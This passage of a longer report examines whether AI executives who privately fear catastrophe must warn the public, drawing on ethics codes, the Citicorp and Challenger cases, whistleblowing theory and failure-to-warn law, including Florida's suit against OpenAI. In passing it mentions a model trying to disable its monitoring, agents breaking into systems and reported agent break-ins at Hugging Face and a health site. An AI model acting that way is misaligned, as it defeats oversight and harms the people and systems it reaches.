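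A bigger problem with the race argument is that developers advertise the power of their models anyway. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within two weeks both companies had warned that AI was moving too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Rivals learn far more from a new model than from its maker's fears about it. A company that promotes its models' capabilities but keeps quiet about their dangers has already encouraged the race, and is withholding information that might slow it.

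Bostrom himself thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. Suppression can backfire, as when Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* made it a bestseller. Sometimes partial information causes the harm, and the remedy is to release more. He also warns that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be skeptical when insiders ask for protection from scrutiny.

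Information hazards justify withholding dangerous instructions, and telling only officials about a weakness while it is being fixed. Software companies routinely defend such delays in public. But an executive who gives a 15% estimate of the risk of catastrophe reveals no instructions. Private warnings also depend on officials being willing to listen. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning researchers had backed in September. An executive whose private warnings are also rejected has a weaker case for keeping the general danger from everyone else.

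### Panic and fatalism

People who hear that AI may kill them might panic or give up. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can activate psychological processes that dry prose would not. Coxon's warning in September 2026 was a rough test, because it reached so many people at once.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults about AI for POLITICO between September 13 and 15. According to SmarterArticles, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, while 48% favored a pause and 31% favored carrying on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI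 companies. These responses don't look like panic, and people who had given up would have little reason to support safety standards.

SmarterArticles is more troubled by how little people do about their fears. Its examples include a London protest that drew about 300 people and a Gallup survey of national worries that didn't have AI as a category. But the protest was in February and the survey in March, so neither can show how people reacted to the warnings in September. Inaction is also hard to interpret. People may be fatalistic, but they may also care more about healthcare or not know what would help.

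Experiments give more control but measure narrower outcomes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied 815 Americans, 97 of whom read a packet of articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, those 97 saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing. That loss of faith might make people fatalistic, but it might also be a sensible response to learning how limited the tests are. The researchers surveyed participants straight after the reading, so they couldn't measure distress or behavior weeks later. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote stories with an AI system about how distant risks could affect their own lives. Across two experiments, the risks came to feel closer but attitudes changed less reliably, which suggests that a warning can frighten people without changing what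 they want done.

There is little evidence that warnings cause panic, and almost none on whether they cause fatalism. Fear of either can still justify wording a warning carefully, or delaying it briefly so that it comes with a plan, but it can't justify a standing policy of silence. An executive could not defend that policy openly without giving the warning, because the defense would be that people may be in danger and would take the news badly.

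### False alarms and sales talk

Serazio (2026) opens *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* with a rogue AI model, dire warnings from researchers and executives, and a call for a moratorium, then reveals that he is describing March 2023. People who have heard several such alarms may stop listening. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, but many people will find them reassuring. Warnings with dates are especially easy to discredit, and if humanity is still here in 2031, critics will quote Coxon's "end of the decade".

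Serazio's main charge is that a warning can be both alarmist and good advertising, because a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilization also sounds capable of handling a customer's email. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that warnings produced the investment boom, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush made people worry.

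In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim that warnings about catastrophic AI risk are a corporate plot. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also points out that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some insiders have also risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he would not sign a promise not to disparage it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

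This is good evidence that the fears are sincere, but it doesn't refute Serazio, who thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. The public seems split, with about half of Public First's respondents thinking that the AI leaders issuing warnings genuinely believed them. Politics may matter as much as sincerity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

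The credibility argument supports issuing fewer, more specific warnings and tying them to new evidence. A developer could publish in advance what would trigger a warning, as weather services do. But the same argument is also a reason not to stay silent for long. Alexander can defend Amodei's sincerity partly because Amodei spoke up when he had no company to promote. If he had first mentioned catastrophe in the weeks before a stock-market listing, the cynics would have a much stronger case.

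### Confidentiality and lawsuits

People tend to treat whatever a chief executive says as the company's position. Hubinger could write "I personally think" and readers would accept the view as his own, but the same phrase from his boss might unsettle customers and investors. Chief executives also know trade secrets that many firms depend on keeping from competitors.

Confidentiality is a reason to protect code, customer data and unreleased research, and a company can say openly that it protects them. Rivals would gain almost nothing from an executive's personal estimate of the risk. If the estimate depends on confidential test results, a chief executive can ask the board for permission to release them more easily than a junior researcher could. Meanwhile, the executive can still share the estimate with the directors, because confidentiality doesn't prevent disclosure to the company's own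 board.

Frank statements about risk may also help someone sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Some people argue that even a ban on misleading statements discourages candor. An executive who fears lawsuits can reasonably have a lawyer check the wording. But as a reason for silence, this fear does very badly on the publicity test, since the executive would have to tell people that the company didn't mention the danger because they might have sued over it.

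### Keeping influence

For an executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe, the most tempting reason to stay silent is that they might lose the power to prevent it by speaking out. Suppose the example executive thinks the risk is 15% under their own leadership but would be 19% under a likely successor. If speaking out carries a one-in-four chance of dismissal, it adds an expected one percentage point of risk (0.25 × 4), so it is worth doing only if the warning itself would reduce the risk by more than that. Another pessimistic interview probably would not, though a warning that led to effective regulation might.

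This argument is weakest in assuming that the insider has much influence. Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. By Alexander's account, Amodei's safety faction usually lost these fights. This is one side's account of one company, but Amodei was arguing openly with his colleagues. An insider who hides the fear from colleagues as well as from the public has even less chance of changing their minds.

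Executives may also overestimate how much candor would hurt their careers. Amodei has publicly estimated the probability of disaster and still runs Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit and later put the odds of doom at 50/50 soon after AI reaches human level. Christiano nevertheless joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as Wilkins reported. These examples include only people whose careers survived their candor, and junior employees with less standing may have more to lose.

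An executive could be justified in delaying disclosure to keep their influence until a particular decision, such as a board vote on whether to train a more dangerous model, while privately warning directors and officials. Without an end date, the same reasoning would allow them to stay silent indefinitely, because influence will be just as useful next year. A chief executive also could not openly defend this policy to the board without revealing that they had been controlling what it heard in order to influence it.

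Someone will eventually ask an executive who has kept quiet about their fears directly whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and a denial will look like the safest way to keep the job. Such denials can also create what Bostrom calls a "norm hazard", in which convenient exceptions weaken fragile norms of truthful reporting. If the public learned that frightened executives routinely deny their fears to stay in charge, it would have no reason to believe any executive's reassurances, even sincere ones from people like LeCun.

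## Engineering ethics codes and whether they bind executives

Silence can be deceptive when a profession requires its members to speak, so it matters whether the head of a frontier AI developer belongs to such a profession. Engineering societies have written rules about disclosing danger, and the codes of three American societies are the most relevant to AI. The example executive would have trouble complying with any of the three, but almost nobody could enforce them against someone in that position.

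### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". This rule suits an employee whose manager ignores a warning, but it fits a chief executive badly because only the board can overrule one. It also doesn't list the public among those to be notified, and another rule forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code authorizes it.

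The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (2018), sets a lower threshold for reporting. Computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though the code warns that careless reports can themselves do harm. Anything that might cause major risk must go to "appropriate parties", which the code doesn't define, so an executive could take it to mean the board. The code also requires extraordinary care over risks in machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently "or it should not be deployed". Frontier developers would reply that they reassess their models all the time. The code places a heightened responsibility on leaders.

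Members of IEEE, the electrical and electronics engineers' society, make the broadest promise, "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The promise applies even if nobody has overruled them, and the word "might" extends it to uncertain dangers. But "factors" are hazards, such as a model that escapes from its tests, while the example executive's 15% is a judgment about hazards. IEEE members also promise to be honest and realistic in estimates "based on available data", and NSPE allows engineers to give public technical opinions based on knowledge of the facts. The codes therefore press engineers to disclose the evidence and permit them to give a candid estimate, but don't clearly require one.

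The codes are much stricter about deception. NSPE tells engineers to avoid statements that omit a material fact, which would rule out the half-truth about passed safety tests. ACM treats deliberately false or misleading claims as violations, so the flat denial would breach its code too.

### What happens to someone who breaks a code

The consequences depend on whether the person holds a state license. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the state engineering board can investigate a licensed engineer after a complaint or on its own initiative. It can discipline an engineer just for refusing to answer its written questions. After making findings, the board can vote by majority to reprove the engineer publicly, suspend the license for up to two years or revoke it. BPELSG's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), the board's own text of the statute, lists deceit, negligence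 and breaches of the board's conduct rules among the grounds for discipline.

A state can also turn a professional society's ethics clause into law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code*, in wording close to NSPE's, requires licensed engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when someone overrules them and the public is in danger.

A society has much less power. Under ACM's enforcement procedures as of 2022, a complaint had to concern a member and normally had to arrive within 180 days of the violation. The chair of the ethics committee could decline it, including when a lawsuit or government investigation covered the same conduct, as one probably would in a scandal at a frontier developer. Otherwise the chair could offer the member a remedy or start a preliminary inquiry, which was meant to take about six months. A member who rejected the chair's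 recommendation could have a hearing before ACM's Council or, in some cases, a panel of three. The Council could impose a sanction only if three-quarters of all its members voted for it. The heaviest sanction was expulsion, which would not stop a chief executive from running the company.

Societies can't do much for people who obey their codes either. *Engineering Ethics* describes Salvador Castro, a medical electronics engineer who found a serious flaw in an infant incubator that his employer, Air-Shields, could have fixed cheaply. The company chose not to, and fired him when he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration. An IEEE society gave him an award in 2001 and promised to file a brief in his wrongful-termination case, but it had no power to give him his job back. (Some newer laws protect AI employees who report dangers.)

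### Why licensing misses AI companies

California requires a license only for civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. It also reserves titles such as "nuclear engineer" and "traffic engineer" for license holders, but not "software engineer".

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6747* contains a further exemption. Outside civil engineering, the licensing chapter doesn't apply to work that a "research and development, or other industrial corporation" or its employees do on the corporation's own products. A frontier developer fits that description very well. Because the exemption is from the whole chapter, even an executive who is a licensed electrical engineer could argue that the board had no authority over the company's AI work.

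NSPE counts such exemptions, in varying degrees, in 53 US states and territories. Its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for their removal, arguing that the public needs someone in the chain of decisions whose duty to safety overrides everything else. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, defended the industrial exemption and said licensing would burden engineers and companies without further benefit to the public. It was willing to reconsider if states made it easier for engineers licensed in one state to practice in another.

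NCEES, the council that runs the US engineering exams, introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it after April 2019. The exam drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings. According to IEEE-USA InSight, many competent software engineers lacked the background for the general engineering exam that they had to pass first. Software engineers can still take an exam in computer engineering, but they have little reason to, because they can build and sell software without a license.

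Most AI executives therefore have no engineering license that a state could revoke. Amodei trained as a physicist and Hassabis as a neuroscientist, and neither needed a state's permission to develop AI models. They could join a professional society and accept its code, but they could also leave the society as soon as someone filed a complaint.

### Citicorp: the engineer who told the owners

Even engineers whom the codes plainly cover have disagreed about whom to warn. William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for the Citicorp tower, a Manhattan skyscraper completed in 1977. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a student phoned him in June 1978. LeMessurier then rechecked his design and found that diagonal winds strained the frame more than he had allowed for. The builders had also bolted joints that he had meant them to weld. KVIA reports that winds strong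 enough to topple the tower would come every 16 years on average if a storm cut the power to the device that steadied it. That is about a 6% chance in any one year, and hurricane season had already begun.

LeMessurier told the building's owners and city officials, and welders strengthened the joints at night. According to Penn State's *Citicorp Center*, 2,000 Red Cross workers stood ready to help with an evacuation, and the repairs took two months. But 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity* reports that nobody notified the building's occupants. Citicorp's bank issued a press release that mentioned extra welding and said the engineers had given assurances that there was no danger. New York's newspapers then went on strike, Hurricane Ella stayed out at sea, and the public learned the truth only when Morgenstern's article appeared in 1995.

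Textbooks later held LeMessurier up as a model. *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* collects some of the tributes, including one that called the episode a "stunning example of good ethics in action". Michael Greenburg, who had access to LeMessurier's private file, recently wrote a history of the episode. ENR's *Book Review* of that history finds less flattering motives but still gives LeMessurier some credit for admitting his mistake.

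By the standards of today's NSPE code, LeMessurier did well on notification. Nobody overruled him, and he told both his client and the authorities. The public reassurance is much harder to defend because it left out the fact office workers most needed. Unlike people warned of extinction, they could have acted on a warning by staying at home on windy days. Even if fear of panic justified a few days' delay, it can't explain why nobody told the public for almost 17 years after the tower was safe.

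Like the Manhattan Project physicists, LeMessurier had a calculation that others could check. The owners did not have to rely on his judgment alone, and they agreed to pay for the repairs.

### Challenger: the engineer who lost the argument

Roger Boisjoly's evidence was less conclusive, and his managers overruled him. He worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned the company's management in a memo that a failure of the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order". The forecast for Challenger's launch was far below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. On January 27, 1986, the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F.

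NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had backed his engineers, changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

Boisjoly had warned his employer, and his client had heard the objection. Under NSPE's current clause he might also have had to warn another authority, but NASA was both the client and the agency in charge of the launch, and he had only a few hours. The codes did not clearly require him to warn the crew, who never heard about the argument and so could not refuse the risk.

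Lund's position was closer to that of an AI executive, since he was an engineer who could change the company's answer. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that Lund should have kept thinking like an engineer. Davis sees a code as an agreement among engineers that lets each of them put safety first without fearing that a colleague will give way. NSPE's code also applies to engineers who go into management. It forbids them to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts, and NSPE adds in a closing note that real people make and carry out company policies. The code still binds an engineer who becomes chief executive, but not a chief executive from another field, such as physics.

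### When whistleblowing becomes a duty

Boisjoly made his objections inside the company and to NASA. The philosopher Richard De George set out when an employee may go further and tell the public, first in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, and then in his textbook *Business Ethics*. Employees may blow the whistle if:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
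2. they have reported the danger to their immediate superior;
3. the superior did nothing effective, and they have tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board.

They are obliged to do so only if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. they have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, at a personal risk worth taking.

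These conditions protect companies from false alarms and employees from pointless sacrifice, but they also excuse people from speaking out in some of the cases where a warning matters most. Boisjoly's data failed to convince NASA the night before the launch, so De George's requirement of convincing evidence might have relieved Boisjoly of any duty to go public, even though he was right. The same requirement might excuse an employee at a frontier developer whose worry is based on a hunch.

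Davis offered a rival account in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, so a theory that requires them to speak only when they would probably prevent it will hardly ever require them to speak. Many are also deeply involved in what their organization does, unlike a passer-by who sees a drowning child. Davis therefore based the duty on complicity. In his view, people who voluntarily joined an organization must reveal what they have learned through their work for it if they believe that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

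This explains what Boisjoly did after the disaster better than De George's account does. He testified and gave documents to the presidential commission that investigated it. He could not save the crew, but if he had stayed silent, he would have been a party to a misleading account of why they died. His colleagues shunned him and he left the company, though he later received an award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

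De George's conditions probably permit the example executive to warn the public once the board has heard the concern and done nothing. They don't require a warning, because a 15% estimate alone would not convince an impartial observer. Even the permission is uncertain, because De George wrote about products that *will* do serious harm.

Under Davis's account, the duty to blow the whistle depends on whether the company is doing wrong now. If imposing a 15% risk of catastrophe on people without their agreement is a serious wrong, the executive contributes to it every day, even if the catastrophe never happens. But an executive who sincerely thinks that rivals would make the risk 20% may not believe that the company is doing wrong. In that case, he has no duty under Davis's theory to blow the whistle, even if he is mistaken about the company.

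If the company is publicly denying the danger, the denial is a much clearer wrong, and the executive who approved it is complicit whatever the true level of risk. But a chief executive rarely needs to be a whistleblower, because someone with the authority to speak for the company can correct the statement.

### A licensed AI profession

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes giving AI engineers a professional duty like that of doctors. Engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products, according to the abstract quoted in *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024). They would also develop technical standards for particular fields and police themselves, which would take some control over design away from companies. Schneier notes that people have been arguing about licensing software engineers for decades. Fordham, where Sharma teaches law, reports that a witness mentioned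 the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing.

Suskind (2025), a surgeon, makes a similar appeal in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. An oath might change how engineers see their work, but it would be no easier to enforce than ACM's code unless a board could take away an engineer's license.

A license would give an engineer in Boisjoly's position some leverage, since a manager could not give the work to someone unlicensed, but it would do less to constrain the manager. Machine Design argues that in companies exempt from licensing, managers and executives focused on profit tend to make the major engineering decisions. If only the people who write and train models needed a license, the example executive could still deny the risk without facing a professional penalty.

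California law suggests a way to close this gap. A business that offers civil, electrical or mechanical engineering must have a licensed engineer as an owner, partner or officer in charge of that work. Under a similar rule for frontier developers, at least one of the company's leaders would hold a license that could be revoked. That person would not have to be the chief executive, but would have a reason to object if the chief executive misled the public about the engineering.

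One objection is that licensed professions tend to protect their own incomes, and Sharma devotes part of the article to countering it. The worry is reasonable. NSPE's code once banned engineers from bidding against each other on price, until a federal court ordered the society to withdraw the rule because it violated antitrust law. An AI profession run by employees of the largest developers might set standards that only those developers could meet.

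A more basic difficulty is deciding what the exam would test. Engineers know how to calculate the wind load on a tower, and a board can tell when one has done it carelessly. Nobody has a comparable method for making superintelligence safe. A board could still discipline people for hiding test results, ignoring incidents or lying about either, because judging those offenses doesn't require a settled science of alignment. It would find it much harder to decide whether an engineer who privately put the risk at 15% and never mentioned it had been incompetent, dishonest or merely unsure.

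## Failure to warn in tort law

A professional society can expel an executive who hides a danger, but a court can make the executive or the company pay for the harm. Tort law compensates people for injuries that others wrongfully cause, and failure to warn is one of its standard claims. In the United States, the injured person generally has to prove five things:

1. the defendant had a duty to warn;
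2. the defendant knew about the danger or should have known;
3. the defendant gave no warning, or an inadequate one;
4. an adequate warning would have prevented the injury;
5. the injury actually happened.

A good lawyer might establish the first three against the example executive's company. The last two are close to impossible to establish for the catastrophe the executive fears, but much easier for smaller injuries, such as the deaths at issue in Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman.

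### Who must warn whom

American courts start from the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. In most states, someone who walks past Singer's drowning child is not liable to the child's parents. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, keeps this rule but makes an exception for people who created the danger. They must use reasonable care, which can include giving a warning, even if they did nothing wrong at first. For example, a driver whose truck breaks down on a dark road through no fault of their own must still take reasonable steps to alert other drivers.

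Tort law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about risks they didn't create. A frontier developer that builds and releases a dangerous model has created a risk, so it can't rely on this rule. But an executive who thinks that only a rival's model is dangerous is legally much like a passer-by who sees a stranger in danger, and can usually keep quiet.

Courts sometimes require people to warn about a danger that someone else poses. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her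 parents, and two months later Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court rejected the objection that a warning would breach confidentiality, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It held that a therapist who recognizes, or should recognize, that a patient poses such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

The California Supreme Court limited *Tarasoff* four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The court found no duty to warn, because he had identified no particular victim and a general warning to the neighborhood would have done little good. *Tarasoff* fits even less well when an AI executive believes that a catastrophe threatens eight billion people. It would fit better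 if a developer learned that a user was planning to kill a named person, although a chatbot's maker does not have a therapist's relationship with its users.

If the example executive's company owes a duty, it is therefore because the company made the dangerous thing. A maker can be liable to people it doesn't know, as a carmaker can be to a pedestrian.

### What a maker has to know and say

The *Restatement*'s separate volume on products treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled, since the traditional definition covers physical goods. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but only where they concerned the design of its app rather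 than the ideas its chatbot expressed.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, requires makers to warn about risks that were known or knowable given the best scientific knowledge generally available when they sold the product. It is unclear whether the 15% estimate meets this test. The company would call the estimate speculation and point to experts who disagree, such as LeCun. The plaintiff would point to the survey Scott Alexander cites, which shows that many AI researchers share the worry. A jury could reasonably find that the risk was knowable even if its size was not.

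A maker does not have to warn people about dangers that are obvious or generally known. After September 2026, a developer could argue that everybody had heard AI might kill them. But this argument covers only the general danger, and few people would know, for example, that a particular model had tried to disable its monitoring.

A warning must also reach the people who need it, in words they can understand. OpenAI admitted in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model could give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. Few parents of teenage users read technical reports, so the admission is stronger evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk than that it adequately warned them.

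Developers often discover dangers after a model is in use. The *Restatement* requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they are unaware of the risk;
- the warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
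- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer can meet all four conditions more easily than most manufacturers, because it has account details for many of its users and can message them in the app. If it found that a model was giving dangerous medical advice, it could warn them the same day. The third condition fails for a risk of extinction, because closing the app protects nobody while the company keeps training models, and people who never used the app cannot do even that.

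The *Restatement* also rejects the idea that a warning makes up for a bad design. If a maker can reasonably remove a danger, it must do so instead of relying on a warning. An AI developer that warned users its product may cause human extinction would therefore have met very little of its duty of care.

### The arithmetic of a warning

Courts often ask whether a precaution was worth its cost. Judge Learned Hand put the question as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was away. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) times the size of the loss (L):

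B < P × L

Suppose a candid warning would cost the example executive's company $500 million in lost sales and legal fees, and the feared catastrophe would kill a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the loss at $10 trillion. At a probability of 15%, P × L is $1.5 trillion, or 3,000 times the burden.

That calculation is too favorable to warning because it assumes that the warning would remove the whole risk. The relevant figure is how much the warning would reduce the risk. The break-even reduction is $500 million ÷ $10 trillion, or 0.005 percentage points, so the warning is worth giving if it would lower the risk from 15% to below 14.995%. The executive's exact estimate matters less than it seems to. If the true risk were 0.1%, the break-even reduction would be the same, but the warning would have to remove a twentieth of the risk instead of one part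 in 3,000.

A warning that might lead to better regulation could pass this test, but a warning that made a rival hurry would fail it, however easy it was to give. The formula thus gives a fairly strong argument that silence is careless, though it doesn't show that a company that stayed silent would have to pay damages.

### Why the claim fails for a catastrophe

The first obstacle is causation, because a plaintiff must show that a warning would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a warning would have removed one part in 3,000 of the risk, 2,999 catastrophes out of 3,000 would have happened anyway. To meet the usual standard of proof, the warning would have had to remove more than half the risk, cutting it from 15% to below 7.5%. The company could therefore be clearly careless under Hand's formula and still win the case.

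In an ordinary case, it is easier to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. A parent can testify that they would have taken a chatbot away from their child if they had known what it might say, and some states presume that people follow adequate warnings. That presumption would not help with a warning to the whole public, which can only work through voters, regulators and rival companies, all of whom might have ignored it.

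The plaintiff must also show an injury. Negligence law generally does not compensate people for exposure to a danger that never materialized, so they would have no claim in the 85% of futures without a catastrophe. In the other 15%, a claim would come too late to prevent the harm, and in the worst cases no courts would remain to hear it.

A developer that lost a lawsuit over a large catastrophe could not pay the damages. Florida's lawyers put OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion. At $10 million a life, 85,000 deaths would use up that entire value, and the million deaths in the example would cost almost twelve times as much as the company is worth. The threat of damages therefore gives the company no more financial reason to avoid killing eight billion people than to avoid killing 85,000.

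### A private belief as evidence

The example executive's 15% estimate might still matter in court if a smaller disaster came first. Suppose one of the company's models disabled a hospital network and patients died. Their families could demand the executive's emails and show the estimate to a jury, since a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. The company would then struggle to claim that nobody there had imagined its models doing serious harm.

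The executive's belief would help a plaintiff only if it concerned the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. An email in which the executive wrote "our agents may break into critical systems and we could lose control of them" is strong evidence in the hospital case. An email in which the executive wrote "15% chance of doom" is weaker evidence, because the executive might have been thinking of engineered viruses. Neither email would prove much in the case of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to stop eating.

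A defendant's private knowledge can also lead to punitive damages on top of compensation for the injury. California allows them where clear and convincing evidence shows malice, which includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. For a corporation to be liable for them, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that state of mind or approved the conduct. A chief executive's fears could therefore satisfy this rule where a junior researcher's might not.

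In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages for a boy badly burned in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto, the car that prompted De George's theory of whistleblowing. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Because Ford's managers knew about a specific defect and how to repair it, they are easier to call malicious than an executive with a general fear and no known remedy, particularly if the executive's company was spending heavily on safety research.

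### When the executive is personally liable

Officers are liable for wrongs that they personally commit, direct or approve, even when acting for the company, but not for everything the company does. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a condominium board made a resident disconnect the outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. An intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors individually, because they allegedly knew of a hazard under their control and failed to act reasonably.

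The example executive's liability would depend on what they did about the warning. An executive who deleted a paragraph on loss of control from the safety page, or who ordered a release over the safety team's objections, took part in the wrong. One who merely held the 15% belief while others made an ordinary decision about product labels probably did not. A flat denial in a television interview is the executive's own act, but a plaintiff would still have to connect it to an injury. Companies often promise to cover their officers' damages and legal costs, so personal liability may cost an executive less than it appears.

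### Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman in the Highlands County circuit court on June 1, 2026. At least two private suits also name Altman as a defendant: Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), in San Francisco, and Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, in a federal court in Florida.

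One of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is failure to warn, and it names every defendant, including Altman. The state calls ChatGPT an inherently dangerous product and accuses the defendants of never warning that it might offer unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. The state repeats the charge in its negligence and consumer-protection counts. The consumer-protection counts carry penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and a violation is willful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

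The state brings the fraudulent-misrepresentation count against OpenAI alone, over the company's advertising, including the line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and the assurance that safety is central to its mission. The state may have left Altman out because OpenAI's own accounts published the advertising. He is still a defendant in a deceptive-practices count, in which the state alleges that the defendants pretended to test ChatGPT adequately.

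Florida's basis for suing Altman personally closely follows the rule about participation. The state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features went into production. Its most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release and did one week of safety evaluation instead of months, and Altman himself overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If Florida can prove that he did, he is much more exposed to personal liability than a chief executive who never saw the test schedule.

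Most of the harms in the complaint have already happened. They include a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six, after the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT how to operate his pistol, and the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT at length. The state also cites a Texas teenager who died after allegedly receiving unsafe advice about combining drugs. Causation will be contested in each case. The gunman, for example, could have learned elsewhere how his pistol worked. Several of the deaths also happened outside Florida, so they are better evidence of what the product can do than of injury to Floridians.

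The complaint uses extinction as evidence of the defendants' knowledge. The state quotes Altman's 2015 remarks about AI wiping out humanity. It also quotes his statement that he keeps guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case AI attacks, though in the original 2016 interview he was also talking about engineered viruses and nuclear war. In the design-defect count, the state argues that a danger the defendants themselves describe as human extinction outweighs any benefit of ChatGPT. It doesn't list extinction among the risks in the failure-to-warn count. Including it would have been awkward, because all the remarks by Altman about extinction that the state quotes were public, and the complaint contains no private estimate that conflicts with his public statements.

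### The request to halt new models

On September 28, 2026, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. The evidence includes break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and at an Australian health statistics site.

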